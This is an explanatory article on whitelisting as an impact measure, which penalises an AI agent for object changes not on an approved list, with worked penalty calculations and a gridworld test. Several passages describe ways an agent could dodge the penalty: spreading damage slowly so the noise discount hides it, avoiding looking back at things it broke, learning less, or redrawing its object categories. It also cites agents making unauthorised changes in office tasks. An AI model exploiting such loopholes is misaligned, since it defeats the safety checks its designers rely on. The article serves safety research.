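# Whitelisting as an impact measure: penalising an AI agent for state changes that are not on an approved list

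## Why penalise an agent for everything except a list of allowed changes?

A whitelist penalty limits the damage an AI agent does while pursuing its goal. The designer lists the changes the agent may make to the objects around it, and the agent loses reward for every other change it causes. Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, proposed the method in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). It is one of a family of proposals called impact measures, which score how much an agent changes the world so that the designer can subtract the score from the agent's reward. An impact measure leaves the agent's goal unchanged, and Turner describes it as an additional precaution.

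Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces those numbers. Impact measures are needed because whatever the designer leaves out of that rule has no influence on what the program learns to do.

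### The box and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and the quickest route goes through a vase of water. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, even if nothing malfunctions. When a reward function covers one aspect of a large environment, the reward does not depend on the state of the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task.

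The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that the agent causes but its task did not call for. In *AI Safety*, a post on measuring such effects, Krakovna (2018) defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective, and counts the vase as one because the robot could easily have gone around it. Amodei and colleagues point out that there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But they expect side effects to be bad on average, because a room that people live or work in is already arranged more or less as they want it, and an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil the arrangement than to improve it.

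They also give a reason for treating the problem in general rather than task by task. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture. If harmful changes are much the same across tasks, one good rule against them could serve many agents.

### Putting a price on impact

The usual notation makes the idea easier to follow. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which here means the position of the robot, the position of the box and the condition of the vase. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. One of the available actions is the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. An impact measure adds one more term, so that the agent learns from

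$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot \text{penalty}.$$

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the penalty as how far the state the agent reaches deviates from a baseline state that the designer chooses. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the task reward. At $\beta = 0$ the agent ignores its impact, and at a very large $\beta$ the penalty for almost any impact outweighs the task reward.

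Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every step it takes. The straight route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase; the way round takes 6 steps and leaves the vase standing. Suppose also that the impact measure charges a penalty of 1, once, for the broken vase. The totals are then:

| Route | No penalty | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 6 | 5 | 3 |
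| Round the vase | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The penalty deters an agent from causing damage only if it exceeds what the agent gains from the damage. Breaking the vase saves two steps, so the robot breaks it if $\beta$ is below 2 and walks round it if $\beta$ is above 2. If the detour took ten extra steps instead of two, a $\beta$ of 3 would no longer protect the vase.

A penalty protects the vase less firmly than a flat prohibition would, but it lets the agent make an irreversible change when the reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with a second case, in which the agent's task is to make an omelette. Breaking an egg is just as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the robot can reach the other side of the room without breaking the vase, and nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette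 however much the designer rewarded it. Under a penalty, if the omelette is worth 20 points and takes three eggs, with a penalty of 1 per egg multiplied by $\beta = 3$, the agent comes out 11 points ahead of doing nothing.

This works only for some reward values. With these figures, any $\beta$ between 2 and about 6.7 saves the vase and allows the omelette. But if the designer values the omelette at 5 points, the agent will make it only if $\beta$ is below about 1.7, and at that setting the robot with the box goes back to breaking vases. No single $\beta$ then gives the right behaviour in both cases. $\beta$ separates damage that earns a lot of reward from damage that earns a little, which is a rough proxy for whether the task calls for the damage. To do better, the penalty itself has to treat eggs and vases differently.

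### Why nobody can list every harm

A designer can protect one vase by writing a penalty for breaking it into the reward function. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could cause many other kinds of disruption, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every one.

Products already on sale bear them out. A survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021), collected several cases. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. Its makers had tested the machine, but the hazard came to light only once people in Asia began using it. The survey also describes a self-driving car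 that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules but soaks people on the pavement, because it is designed to minimise travel time and so does not slow down for puddles.

Saisubramanian and colleagues trace such oversights partly to the difficulty of thinking of harms in advance, and partly to differences between where designers test a system and where customers use it. People also differ in what they mind, so a change that one household would never notice may upset another. More effort at the design stage would reduce the number of omissions, but the designer would still have no way of knowing whether any remained.

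*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) treats avoiding side effects as a version of the "frame problem", an older problem in logic-based AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it as the problem of describing what an action changes without also having to list the countless things it leaves unchanged. Logicians largely solved the technical form of the problem by assuming that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary.

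### Why a plain measure of distance fails

An impact measure also needs a default, and the simplest option is to penalise all change. The designer picks some distance $d$ between states and penalises the agent according to how far the world has moved. The crudest version uses the distance between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues call this "very naive" because the agent will also resist changes caused by nature or other people. Comparing the present state with what would have happened without the agent partly solves this problem, but a better baseline doesn't fix the faults in the distance itself.

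One of these is symmetry, which means that the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a shelf. If the robot does nothing, the vase will shatter; if the robot catches it, the vase will stay whole. The distance between those two outcomes is the same as when the robot smashes a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for saving a vase as for breaking one, a point Turner credits to Krakovna. Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties equally.

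A distance measure also counts many changes that nobody cares about. Turner's example is total particle displacement, the sum of how far every particle has moved. A room of 50 cubic metres holds about forty times as many air molecules as a one-kilogram vase has atoms. If the robot's detour around the vase shifts the air by two centimetres on average, that adds roughly as much displacement as carrying the whole vase eighty centimetres, so the careful route could easily score worse than the destructive one. The problem is worse beyond the room because, as Turner notes, the definition isn't limited to events on Earth, and random motion in the rest of the universe would drown out anything a robot does.

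A coarser description of the world would leave out the air, but then the result depends on who writes the description. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is either a constant feature of the room or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a more extreme example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which every particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes an astronomical number of things at once. Nobody would measure impact by counting fridgeons, but to rule them out, someone has to decide which kinds of thing count, because a distance formula does not specify this.

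Even a sensible distance measure would penalise the good that the agent was meant to do. Turner quotes an example from Taylor and colleagues in which an AI system has to build a house for a homeless family. Pulling down the neighbours' houses for materials would be a large effect, and the system should avoid it. The improvement in the family's life would also be a large effect, but it is the purpose of the task.

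### Turning the list round

Turner's proposal still penalises change by default but adds a list of exceptions. He summarises the idea as "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else." The agent first divides the world into kinds of object, such as chairs, phones and people. This set of kinds is its object scheme, or "ontology", and it determines which things count. A transition is the change of one object from one kind or condition to another, such as from vase to shards, and the whitelist contains the transitions that the agent may cause without penalty. Turner computes the penalty from shifts in the agent's beliefs about what each object is.

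The agent can learn the list from demonstrations, so the designer does not have to write the entries by hand. Rohin Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #11*, a weekly digest of AI safety research, explains that people can demonstrate acceptable behaviour and let the agent add every transition they show to the list. His example of a transition is a carrot becoming carrot slices. After watching a cook slice carrots and break eggs, a kitchen robot may do both without penalty.

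Once "egg to broken egg" is on the list, breaking eggs adds no penalty, so the designer can set $\beta$ as high as the safety of the vases requires without discouraging the agent from making the omelette. Stirring the air isn't penalised either, since air that has moved is still air. Because each entry has a direction, a designer can also allow "shards to vase" without allowing "vase to shards", which no symmetric distance could do. A comment below Turner's post calls this directedness a very important property, since it lets the penalty distinguish causing an irreversible effect from preventing one.

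The main advantage of a whitelist, though, is that it can penalise harms nobody foresaw. An object scheme with 50 kinds of object has 2,450 possible transitions between them. To write a whitelist, a designer has to identify only the few transitions that the task requires, rather than every harmful one, as a list of forbidden transitions would demand. Turner gives the example of an agent that must find the shortest path of blue tiles to a goal and happens to have a can of blue spray paint. An ordinary agent may learn to paint the red tiles blue. A designer could well fail to foresee this, but a whitelisting agent would still lose reward for it because "red tile to blue tile" is not on the whitelist.

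Shah compares the approach to computer security, where engineers also prefer lists of what is permitted to lists of what is forbidden, because omissions from a list of permissions are easier to notice. Someone mistakenly denied access to a file will complain and soon get it, whereas a failure to block an intruder may go unnoticed for years because everything appears to work normally. The comparison is imperfect because a computer refuses requests that aren't permitted, while a whitelist penalty only reduces the agent's reward for making an unlisted change. If $\beta$ is low or the task reward is large enough, the agent will still make the change.

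If the penalty is high enough, an omission from the whitelist should be as harmless as the forgotten file permission. Suppose the kitchen robot's list lacks the entry for eggs and $\beta$ is 7. Breaking three eggs then incurs a penalty of 21 points, while the omelette earns 20, so the robot does better by standing still. Its owner gets no breakfast but can add the missing entry. Shah calls this "safe by default" because forgetting an item limits the agent and does not lead to catastrophe. Turner also claims that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not unsafe behaviour. He was fairly confident that the method would contribute to safety in the short and medium term, but sceptical that it would hold up in much more capable systems. The claim covers only missing entries and assumes that the changes already on the list are harmless wherever the agent makes them.

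## How is the whitelist penalty computed?

At every time step, the agent estimates the probability that each object around it is of each kind, acts, and estimates again. If probability has shifted from one kind to another and the whitelist does not include that change, the agent loses reward in proportion to the amount shifted. "Vase" and "shards" count as different kinds, just as "vase" and "chair" do.

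### From a scene to a charge

The agent first has to divide its surroundings into objects and track each one between time steps, because the penalty compares each object with its earlier state. Turner expected existing software for outlining and tracking objects in images to do most of this work. The agent's object categories can leave out some things, such as the sky, and they don't need to include a forest, a tree in it and the tree's bark all at once. But they must describe most bad side effects, at least indirectly. For example, Turner notes that even if pollution has no category, it generally changes objects that do.

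Shah notes that the output of an object detector could serve as the scheme in the systems of 2018. But he was reluctant to assume that anyone can point to one part of an AI system and call it the system's ontology. A designer who attaches a separate detector knows where the object kinds are represented, but a single large network trained from camera image to action may have no distinct part that represents them.

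A detector is rarely certain, so the agent keeps a probability distribution for each object, which gives the probability of each kind and adds up to 1. Suppose the robot's distribution for the thing on the table is 0.9 for "vase" and 0.1 for "shards". After the robot swings its arm and looks again, the distribution is 0.1 for "vase" and 0.9 for "shards", so a probability of 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards". The penalty is 0.8 if "vase to shards" is not on the whitelist and zero if it is.

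Written out for a whole scene, with $W$ for the whitelist and $m_i(a,b)$ for the probability that moved from kind $a$ to a different kind $b$ in object $i$, the penalty for one time step is

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \; \sum_{(a,b)\, \notin\, W} m_i(a,b).$$

A less certain detector lowers the penalty for the same damage. At $\beta = 3$, the penalty for breaking the vase is 2.4 points. In the box-moving example, where breaking the vase gained the robot 2 points, $\beta$ would now have to exceed 2.5 instead of 2 to protect the vase.

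Since the penalty depends only on the beliefs before and after a step, every whitelist in effect defines a new reward function. Turner pointed this out in the comments on his post, and concluded that the method should work with a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms and add little computation.

Shah's summary describes a simpler version, in which an effect occurs when the agent's best guess about an object's kind changes from A to B. The two versions agree when a vase plainly shatters and differ when the evidence is weak. If belief in "vase" falls from 0.9 to 0.55, the best guess is still "vase", so the simpler version gives no penalty, while Turner's probability version gives one of 0.35. If belief falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the simpler version registers a complete change and Turner's a shift of 0.02. Turner's version avoids this abrupt jump but has to handle many small, meaningless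 shifts.

Each entry on the list is a change to a single object, and Turner warns against reading the entries as changes to the whole state of the world. A room with ten objects, each of which could be any of 50 kinds, has $50^{10}$ possible arrangements, or nearly $10^{17}$. Permitted changes between arrangements would have to be selected from all the pairs of those, whereas there are only 2,450 possible changes from one kind of object to another. Turner compares this to a Bayesian network, a standard way of replacing one unmanageable table of probabilities with many small ones.

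Nor does an entry give the agent a free hand with an object. "Carrot to carrot slices" leaves "carrot to ash" at full price.

### Where the probability went

With two kinds of object, any probability that one loses goes to the other. The transfers are also easy to work out with three kinds if only one loses probability. Suppose "vase" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while "shards" rises from 0.05 to 0.6 and "mosaic" from 0.05 to 0.3. Only "vase" fell, so it lost 0.55 to "shards" and 0.25 to "mosaic". If the whitelist allows vases to become mosaics but not shards, the penalty is 0.55.

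The amounts become ambiguous when at least two kinds lose probability and at least two gain it. Suppose the robot believes a smooth white object is an egg with probability 0.5 and a small vase with probability 0.5. It drops the object and then believes it is a broken egg with probability 0.5 and shards with probability 0.5. The list allows only "egg to broken egg". The sensible reading is that 0.5 moved from "egg" to "broken egg" and 0.5 from "vase" to "shards", which gives a penalty of 0.5. But the probabilities fit equally well with eggs turning into shards and vases turning into broken eggs, which gives a penalty of 1.

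Turner's post omits some details for brevity and gives no rule for this case. One possible rule shares out each loss in proportion to the gains. If $L_a$ is the amount that kind $a$ lost, $G_b$ the amount that kind $b$ gained and $T$ the total that moved, then

$$m(a,b) = \frac{L_a \, G_b}{T}.$$

For the white object, this gives four movements of 0.25 each. Only one is on the whitelist, so the penalty is 0.75, part of which is for turning a vase into a broken egg. Another rule picks the allocation with the lowest penalty. It gives the correct penalty of 0.5 here, but it favours the agent whenever the allocation is uncertain.

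Another problem is that the agent can be penalised for learning something. Suppose the robot switches on a lamp and sees that what it took for a vase is a jug. Its belief shifts from "vase" to "jug", and it is penalised even though the object hasn't changed. A commenter on Turner's post objected that penalising shifts in probability can reward an agent for learning as little as possible. Turner said he had noticed this too, but considered it part of the separate problem of getting agents to want to learn about the world.

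The same commenter saw a loophole in the opposite direction. A robot that has already decided to break the vase expects shards, so its expectations do not change when they appear. Turner replied that the penalty compares the agent's distribution for an object at time $t$ with its distribution for the object at time $t+1$, not what the agent expected with what it found. The robot is therefore penalised if the vase is whole at one moment and in pieces at the next, however long ago it planned to break it.

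A joint estimate would handle both the white object and the lamp. After each step, the agent would set $m(a,b)$ to the probability, given everything it has now seen, that the object was of kind $a$ before the step and is of kind $b$ now. Once the lamp is on, the robot concludes that the object was a jug all along, so it records no change. For the white object, the robot would need to know that eggs do not break into porcelain. A joint estimate therefore requires a model of how things change, whereas comparing two separate distributions requires only a detector.

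### Discounting noise

A detector's confidence varies from one image to the next even when nobody touches the objects. In Turner's simulated rooms, its confidence in an object's true kind varies randomly around an average of 0.8. If the standard deviation is 0.075 and the detector produces a fresh value at every step, two successive values differ by about 0.085 on average. In a room with ten untouched objects, a walk of 20 steps would then add about 17 to the penalty, while breaking a vase adds at most 1, so the agent could hardly tell a careful route from a destructive one.

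Turner therefore reduces each penalty according to the probability that the shift in belief came from noise, using what he describes as a Bayesian approach. Suppose, for example, that the reduction is proportional, so a shift that is 99% likely to be noise counts for only a hundredth of its size. The penalty of 17 for the untouched room then falls to 0.17. A sudden shift of 0.8, which is more than ten standard deviations of the detector's readings, is almost certainly real and keeps nearly all of its penalty. In tests on small grid worlds, Turner's approach let the agent finish its tasks without breaking anything at reasonable levels of noise.

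The discount also lets the agent avoid most of the penalty. If the robot wears the vase down so slowly that belief shifts by only 0.01 per step, each shift looks like noise. After 80 steps the vase is gone, and at a 99% discount the total penalty is 0.008 instead of 0.8. Turner acknowledges that an agent could spread its side effects over long periods like this. He says the problem disappears if the beliefs contain no noise to discount, which he presumes would be true of an advanced agent. For a robot with an ordinary camera, the designer could have the agent compare its present beliefs with much older ones, which would reveal the full shift of 0.8.

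### Learning the list, and the direction of its entries

To learn the list from videos of acceptable behaviour, the agent finds the objects in each video, follows them and notes which ones change kind, as it does in its own surroundings. Shah at first worried that whitelisting would repeat a weakness of older, rule-based AI, in which people had to write out far too many cases by hand before a program could do anything realistic. He came to think the method could scale because the agent could learn the list from demonstrations and because the list could work on learned representations of objects instead of named kinds.

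Errors matter more while the agent is building its whitelist than when it is at work. If the detector misreads one frame of a video and takes a whole vase for shards, the agent may add "vase to shards" to its list and then be able to break vases without penalty. Likewise, if the cook in the video drops a glass, the agent may add "glass to shards". When the agent is at work, one misread frame only reduces its reward slightly. A designer would therefore want much stronger evidence for adding an entry than for imposing a penalty.

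Since each entry has a direction, one can picture the list as dots, one for each kind, with an arrow for each permitted change. Arrows can form chains, and this led to a disagreement. Turner states in his post that the whitelist is provably closed under transitivity, meaning that if it allows a change from A to B and one from B to C, it also allows the change from A to C. For example, if a joiner's robot may turn logs into planks and planks into tables, then on Turner's view it may also turn logs into tables.

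A commenter replied that this holds only if the agent can make every change on the list and the time and resources required don't matter. The list has no arrow from "log" to "table", so the robot has to make planks first, which may be much harder than making the table directly, or impossible if the robot has no saw. Turner agreed that in practice the direct change might take extra time or resources. He explained that his point was about preferences, and that people who accept the changes from A to B and from B to C should not object if A becomes C over time. The commenter suggested computing the missing arrows and adding them to the list, a routine calculation for this kind of network.

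The extra arrows are useful in practice because, without them, the penalty depends on how often the agent looks. Suppose a robot makes a log into planks and then a table. If it checks its bench every minute, it sees each step and receives no penalty. If it does the same work but checks once a day, it sees a log become a table, finds no whitelist entry for that, and is penalised for a full change.

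However, adding changes that combine several approved ones is not always safe. A household robot may have permission to turn a tree into logs, logs into firewood and firewood into ash. The completed list then contains "tree to ash", which also covers burning a standing tree. People can approve each stage and still object to skipping stages, because the harm may depend on how the change happens.

### Replacing kinds with distances

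Named kinds are a crude way to classify objects, since a chipped vase is still a vase in most object schemes. They also don't account for the likeness between a bowl that appeared in the demonstrations and one that didn't. Turner calls the version with kinds a rough approximation of the real question, which is what objects may change and in what ways. His second version replaces the kinds with points in a latent space, a learned numerical space in which similar objects lie near each other. He thinks it's reasonable to expect this property of a well-constructed space, but says the idea needs further investigation.

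In this version the agent records each demonstrated change as a pair of points, the start and the end. When an object later moves from $z_1$ to $z_2$, the agent looks for the demonstrated change that resembles the movement most closely and pays for the difference:

$$\text{Dissimilarity}(z_1, z_2) = \min_{(z_{\text{start}},\, z_{\text{end}}) \in W} \big[\, d(z_1, z_{\text{start}}) + d(z_2, z_{\text{end}}) \,\big],$$

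where $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance. Turner suggests picturing the entries as one-way wormholes. An object that enters exactly at the start of one and leaves exactly at its end travels free, and the agent pays for any distance between the object's own endpoints and those of the wormhole.

In a two-dimensional example, the whitelist has one entry, the change from (0,0) to (1,0). Repeating that change exactly gives a penalty of 0. A similar change, from (0, 0.1) to (1, 0.1), starts and ends 0.1 away from the listed points, so its penalty is 0.2. The reverse change, from (1,0) to (0,0), is off by 1 at each end, so its penalty is 2. The penalty depends on direction, even though straight-line distance is symmetric, because the formula compares start with start and end with end.

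Now take an object that stays where it is, at (0,0). Its start matches the entry's start exactly, but its end is 1 away from the entry's end, so it costs 1 to do nothing. The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, shows that this happens everywhere. For any object at rest at a point $z$,

$$d(z, z_{\text{start}}) + d(z, z_{\text{end}}) \;\geq\; d(z_{\text{start}}, z_{\text{end}}).$$

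An object that never changes therefore incurs a penalty of at least the length of the shortest change on the list, and the penalty is far larger for an object that resembles nothing in the demonstrations. An untouched vase at (3,4) is 5 away from the entry's start and about 4.47 away from its end, so the penalty is 9.47 at every step. If the robot turned the vase into whatever lies at (1,0), the penalty would be 5 once and 1 per step after that. If the formula were applied to every object at every step, the robot would incur a smaller penalty for destroying the vase than for leaving it alone.

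Turner cannot have intended this, since he starts from the principle that any movement in the latent space is undesirable. He also introduces the formula for an "observed change", so he may have meant to exempt objects at rest. But a bare exemption would break down with the first trace of noise. If the vase's estimated position shifted by a thousandth, the robot would again owe about 9.47. A better repair is to let the agent pay for the direct distance whenever that is cheaper:

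$$\text{penalty}(z_1, z_2) = \min\big\{\, d(z_1, z_2),\; \text{Dissimilarity}(z_1, z_2) \,\big\}.$$

This amounts to adding "stays as it is" to the whitelist for every point in the space. An object at rest now incurs no penalty, and the penalty for a small change is at most the size of that change. Changes that resemble a demonstrated one are still penalised less.

| Change, with (0,0) → (1,0) on the list | Turner's formula | With the repair |
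|---|---|---|
| (0,0) → (1,0), the listed change | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.1) → (1, 0.1), a near copy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1,0) → (0,0), the reverse | 2 | 1 |
| (0,0), no change | 1 | 0 |
| (3,4), no change | 9.47 | 0 |
| (3,4) → (1,0) | 5 | 4.47 |

Chains are harder to handle here than with named kinds, as Turner remarked when the commenter proposed completing the list. Named kinds either match or they don't, but one wormhole can end near the start of another without quite meeting it. Suppose a second entry runs from (1.1, 0) to (2, 0). An object that goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0) incurs no penalty on the first step, because it follows the first entry exactly. On the second step it misses the start of the second entry by 0.1, so the total penalty is 0.1. If the object instead goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in one step, the best match is the first entry alone, which ends 1 away from the destination,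 so the penalty is 1. To make the two penalties agree, the agent would have to search for the route with the lowest total penalty through any number of wormholes. With a long list, such routes could give low penalties to many changes that nobody ever demonstrated.

Turner mentions that latent spaces have the further advantage of allowing generative previews. A model that can turn points in the space back into pictures could presumably show a designer what an untried change with a low penalty would look like before the agent makes it.

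### Painted tiles and traffic lights

Demonstrations cover only some of the changes that people would accept, so the agent has to generalise from them. Shah doubted that it could do this well. Suppose the object scheme distinguishes tiles by colour, and the designer wants to allow the agent to paint any tile. The list then needs a separate entry for every ordered pair of colours, such as "red tile to blue tile" and "blue tile to red tile". Six colours require 30 entries, and the demonstrations won't contain them all. The agent could infer the missing entries from the ones it has seen, for example by assuming that the reverse of an allowed change is also allowed. Shah asks what would then prevent an AI that controls traffic lights from inferring "green light to red light" from "red light to green light", even though drivers have no time to stop if the light skips amber.

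Turner conceded that one might have to accept this problem, though he thought it unclear how serious it was. He did not see how one could expect sensible generalisation along these lines. He suggested that, in a latent space, one demonstration of tile-painting might lower the penalty for other paint jobs without reducing it to zero.

Under the repaired formula, the whitelist reduces the penalty for near copies of what the demonstrator did, but not for painting tiles in general. If red tiles are at (0,0), blue at (1,0) and yellow at (0,1), and "red to blue" is on the list, then painting a red tile a slightly different blue, at (1.1, 0), incurs a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1.1. Painting it yellow incurs a penalty of 1, the direct distance, as it would with an empty list. Repainting a blue tile red also incurs a penalty of 1. If red and green traffic lights are at (0,0) and (1,0), and "red to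 green" is on the list, a change from green to red also gets the full penalty, which is what the designer wants. The distances are the same in both cases, so a rule that reduced the penalty for reversing a tile change would also reduce it for reversing a light change.

Completing the chains makes the traffic light case worse. A designer would allow the three changes an ordinary signal makes: red to green, green to amber and amber to red. Combining the last two adds "green to red", the jump that the list was supposed to exclude. Whenever permitted changes form a loop, completing the list allows every change between the kinds in the loop, in both directions.

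The designer can avoid the 30 entries by treating tiles of every colour as the same kind of object. Painting a tile then incurs no penalty, and signals can still have separate kinds for red, amber and green. But the agent that had to find a path of blue tiles could spray the red ones blue without losing any reward.

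## What did the test show, and which harms does the list miss?

Turner tested the penalty in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares, here at most five by five. The agent had to reach a goal square as quickly as possible, and its task reward did not depend on the breakable objects in the room. Turner compared two agents that used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation and corrects the estimates as it gains experience. One agent learned from the task reward alone, while the other also received the whitelist penalty.

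The simulator, rather than a camera, supplied both agents with the objects and the noisy confidence readings centred on 0.8. Turner raised the standard deviation of these readings from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. At 0.175, an untouched vase could easily score 0.6 at one moment and nearly 1 at the next.

The plain agent broke more than 80 objects at every noise level. The penalised agent broke almost none, but as the noise grew it began to leave tasks unfinished, in up to about 10 of the 100 rooms. This fits Turner's claim that the method's mistakes lead to missed opportunities rather than damage.

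The test was easy in that Turner scored the agents on broken objects, which is also what the penalty penalises. The experiment could show that the agent responds to the penalty, but it could not reveal harms that the penalty misses, because the rooms contained none. Only the agent acted in them, so it was always clear who had broken a vase, and every breakage was immediate. A Q-learning agent also has to break some vases before it learns that breaking them reduces its reward. Turner did not claim to make training safe, though he expected an agent with some foresight to avoid actions likely to cause unlisted changes.

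In the comments, he described the experiment as a relaxed version of the problem. He had assumed "a friendly ontology", meaning a way of classifying objects that suits the whitelist, to see what difficulties remained. Without that assumption, the agent receives little or no penalty for several kinds of harm.

### Damage that leaves the object's kind unchanged

Turner gives the example of a robot passing a strong magnet over a hard drive. The robot sees a hard drive before and after, so no probability changes and the penalty is zero, even though the owner has lost every file. A latent space learned from pictures gives the same result, because the drive looks identical before and after and so occupies the same point. Turner saw no sensible way to represent information in either version of the method.

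A designer could add "full drive" and "blank drive" to the object scheme, but the agent would then have to read the drive to tell them apart, and a magnet that destroyed only one folder would still leave a full drive. With finer categories, the whitelist would have to separate harmful changes from the harmless rewriting of files that a working computer does all day. This gap is more serious now that many agents work only with information. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, found that agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, none of which would have been visible to a camera.

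The penalty also ignores where objects are. A cleaning robot that knocks a ring down a drain is not penalised, because the object is still a ring. A commenter on Turner's post proposed a middle category of objects that the agent may handle as long as they remain usable. The agent could pick up a book, but could not leave it out of reach or make it illegible. Turner replied that "out of reach" depends on who is reaching, and that the worst displacements also cause changes that are not on the list. For example, moving people into space without protection would kill them, and the agent would be penalised for their deaths.

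The commenter answered with a milder case, in which people drop things undamaged where nobody can get them back. Turner admitted that he hadn't thought of this and was tempted to leave it to the agent's goal, which should include some concern for the effort of retrieving things. But an impact measure is supposed to cover what the designer left out of the goal, so Turner was in effect conceding the point. The commenter's proposal would also take a lot of work, since somebody would have to define "usable" for almost every kind of object, or the agent would have to learn it. Turner preferred a simpler design and hoped that a rich latent space would capture such distinctions by itself. However, a space that recorded only an object's appearance would not register a lost ring, and adding position would mean penalising the robot for pushing in a chair.

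The discount for noise leaves slow damage mostly unpenalised, which weakens Turner's answer about pollution. Pollution does change objects that have a category, but usually gradually. Suppose a machine's fumes lower the agent's belief in "healthy tree" by 0.001 a day for each of 500 trees. After two years each belief has fallen by 0.73, and the full penalty would be 365. If the agent treats every daily shift as 99% likely to be noise, the penalty is only 3.65, less than for breaking four vases. Comparing the trees with the agent's beliefs from two years earlier would restore the full penalty. But trees also die of drought and disease, and the agent would then be penalised for those deaths too.

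### Objects that leave view

The penalty works only if the agent can keep track of which object is which. Turner asked what distinguishes an object that has left the frame from one that has vanished. Suppose the robot nudges a vase towards the edge of a shelf, turns away, and turns back to find shards. If the tracking software links the shards to the vase, the robot receives the full penalty. If it registers the shards as a new object, it has no earlier belief to compare them with, and the robot receives no penalty. Turner concluded that the agent must understand that objects persist and that they can keep changing while it looks elsewhere.

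Researchers now test this ability in world models, which predict or generate what a scene will look like next. A robot could use such a model to keep track of things it can't see. *World Observer* (2026) groups the usual failures as "lost, frozen, and impostor" states: when the camera returns, the object is missing, has not changed since the camera left, or has become a different object. If the vase is lost or becomes an impostor, the robot loses the link between the vase's earlier and later states that the penalty depends on. If the vase is frozen, the robot still records it as whole after it breaks. The robot receives the full penalty if it looks back and sees the shards but no penalty if it never looks back, so it has an incentive not to look.

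Freezing appears to be common. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 video generators on scenes such as a cat jumping onto a bed while the camera turns away. When the camera came back, the models tended to resume the scene where they had left it, with the cat still on the floor. Scaling up one model from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters did not help, as its score for showing the correct state on return fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The failures were concentrated in objects that change condition in place, rather than objects that move, and a whitelist has to detect changes of condition.

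Some of these failures are easy to repair. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, studied V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. They hid a ball and checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden area was closer to a scene with the ball or to one without it. When the rest of the frame stayed visible, the prediction for a moving ball switched to "no ball" within 0.3 seconds. Half a second after a box closed over the ball, the prediction contained the ball in only 2% of scenes. Yet the part of the model that encodes the video still held information about the box's contents after 3.5 seconds, which the part that makes predictions failed to use. After 3,000 steps of extra training on simulated containers, the share of scenes in which the model kept the ball in its prediction rose from 5% to 100%.

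A robot may also need to remember which of several identical boxes holds the vase. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* by hiding a ball under one of three cups and swapping the cups, so a guess is right 33% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 found the ball in 96% of games with five swaps but only 34% of games with sixteen. GPT-6 Sol found it in 84% and 78%, respectively. Both models reasoned in writing before they answered. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and the slightly older Claude Opus 5 did no better than chance. A smaller model that Ye and colleagues modified to carry information forward from frame to frame scored 100% with five swaps and 91% with sixteen. Current methods can therefore track long sequences of hidden movements, though not every leading model can do so yet.

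### When the agent redraws its objects

Better tracking does not help if the agent's model of what the objects are changes. An agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world, and may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

Turner applied the idea to a tiled floor. "Floor to tiles" is not on the whitelist, so the agent leaves the floor alone. Later it comes to represent the floor as a collection of separate tiles. A tile that the agent pries up remains a tile, so removing it incurs no penalty. The basic penalty might apply once, when the agent's belief shifts from "floor" to "tiles", but the agent could then take up the whole floor without further penalty. Similarly, if the agent came to represent a vase as forty touching pieces of porcelain, breaking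 the vase would only move the pieces, and the penalty does not cover movement.

People usually keep their values after discoveries of this sort. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which examines agents that are part of the world they reason about, attributes this to human values not being defined at the lowest level of description. Someone who learns that a table is made of atoms still wants the table. Similarly, a whitelist of everyday objects could still work after the agent learns new physics, provided the agent keeps its everyday model alongside the new one. The tiled floor is a harder case because "floor" and "tile" are both correct everyday descriptions.

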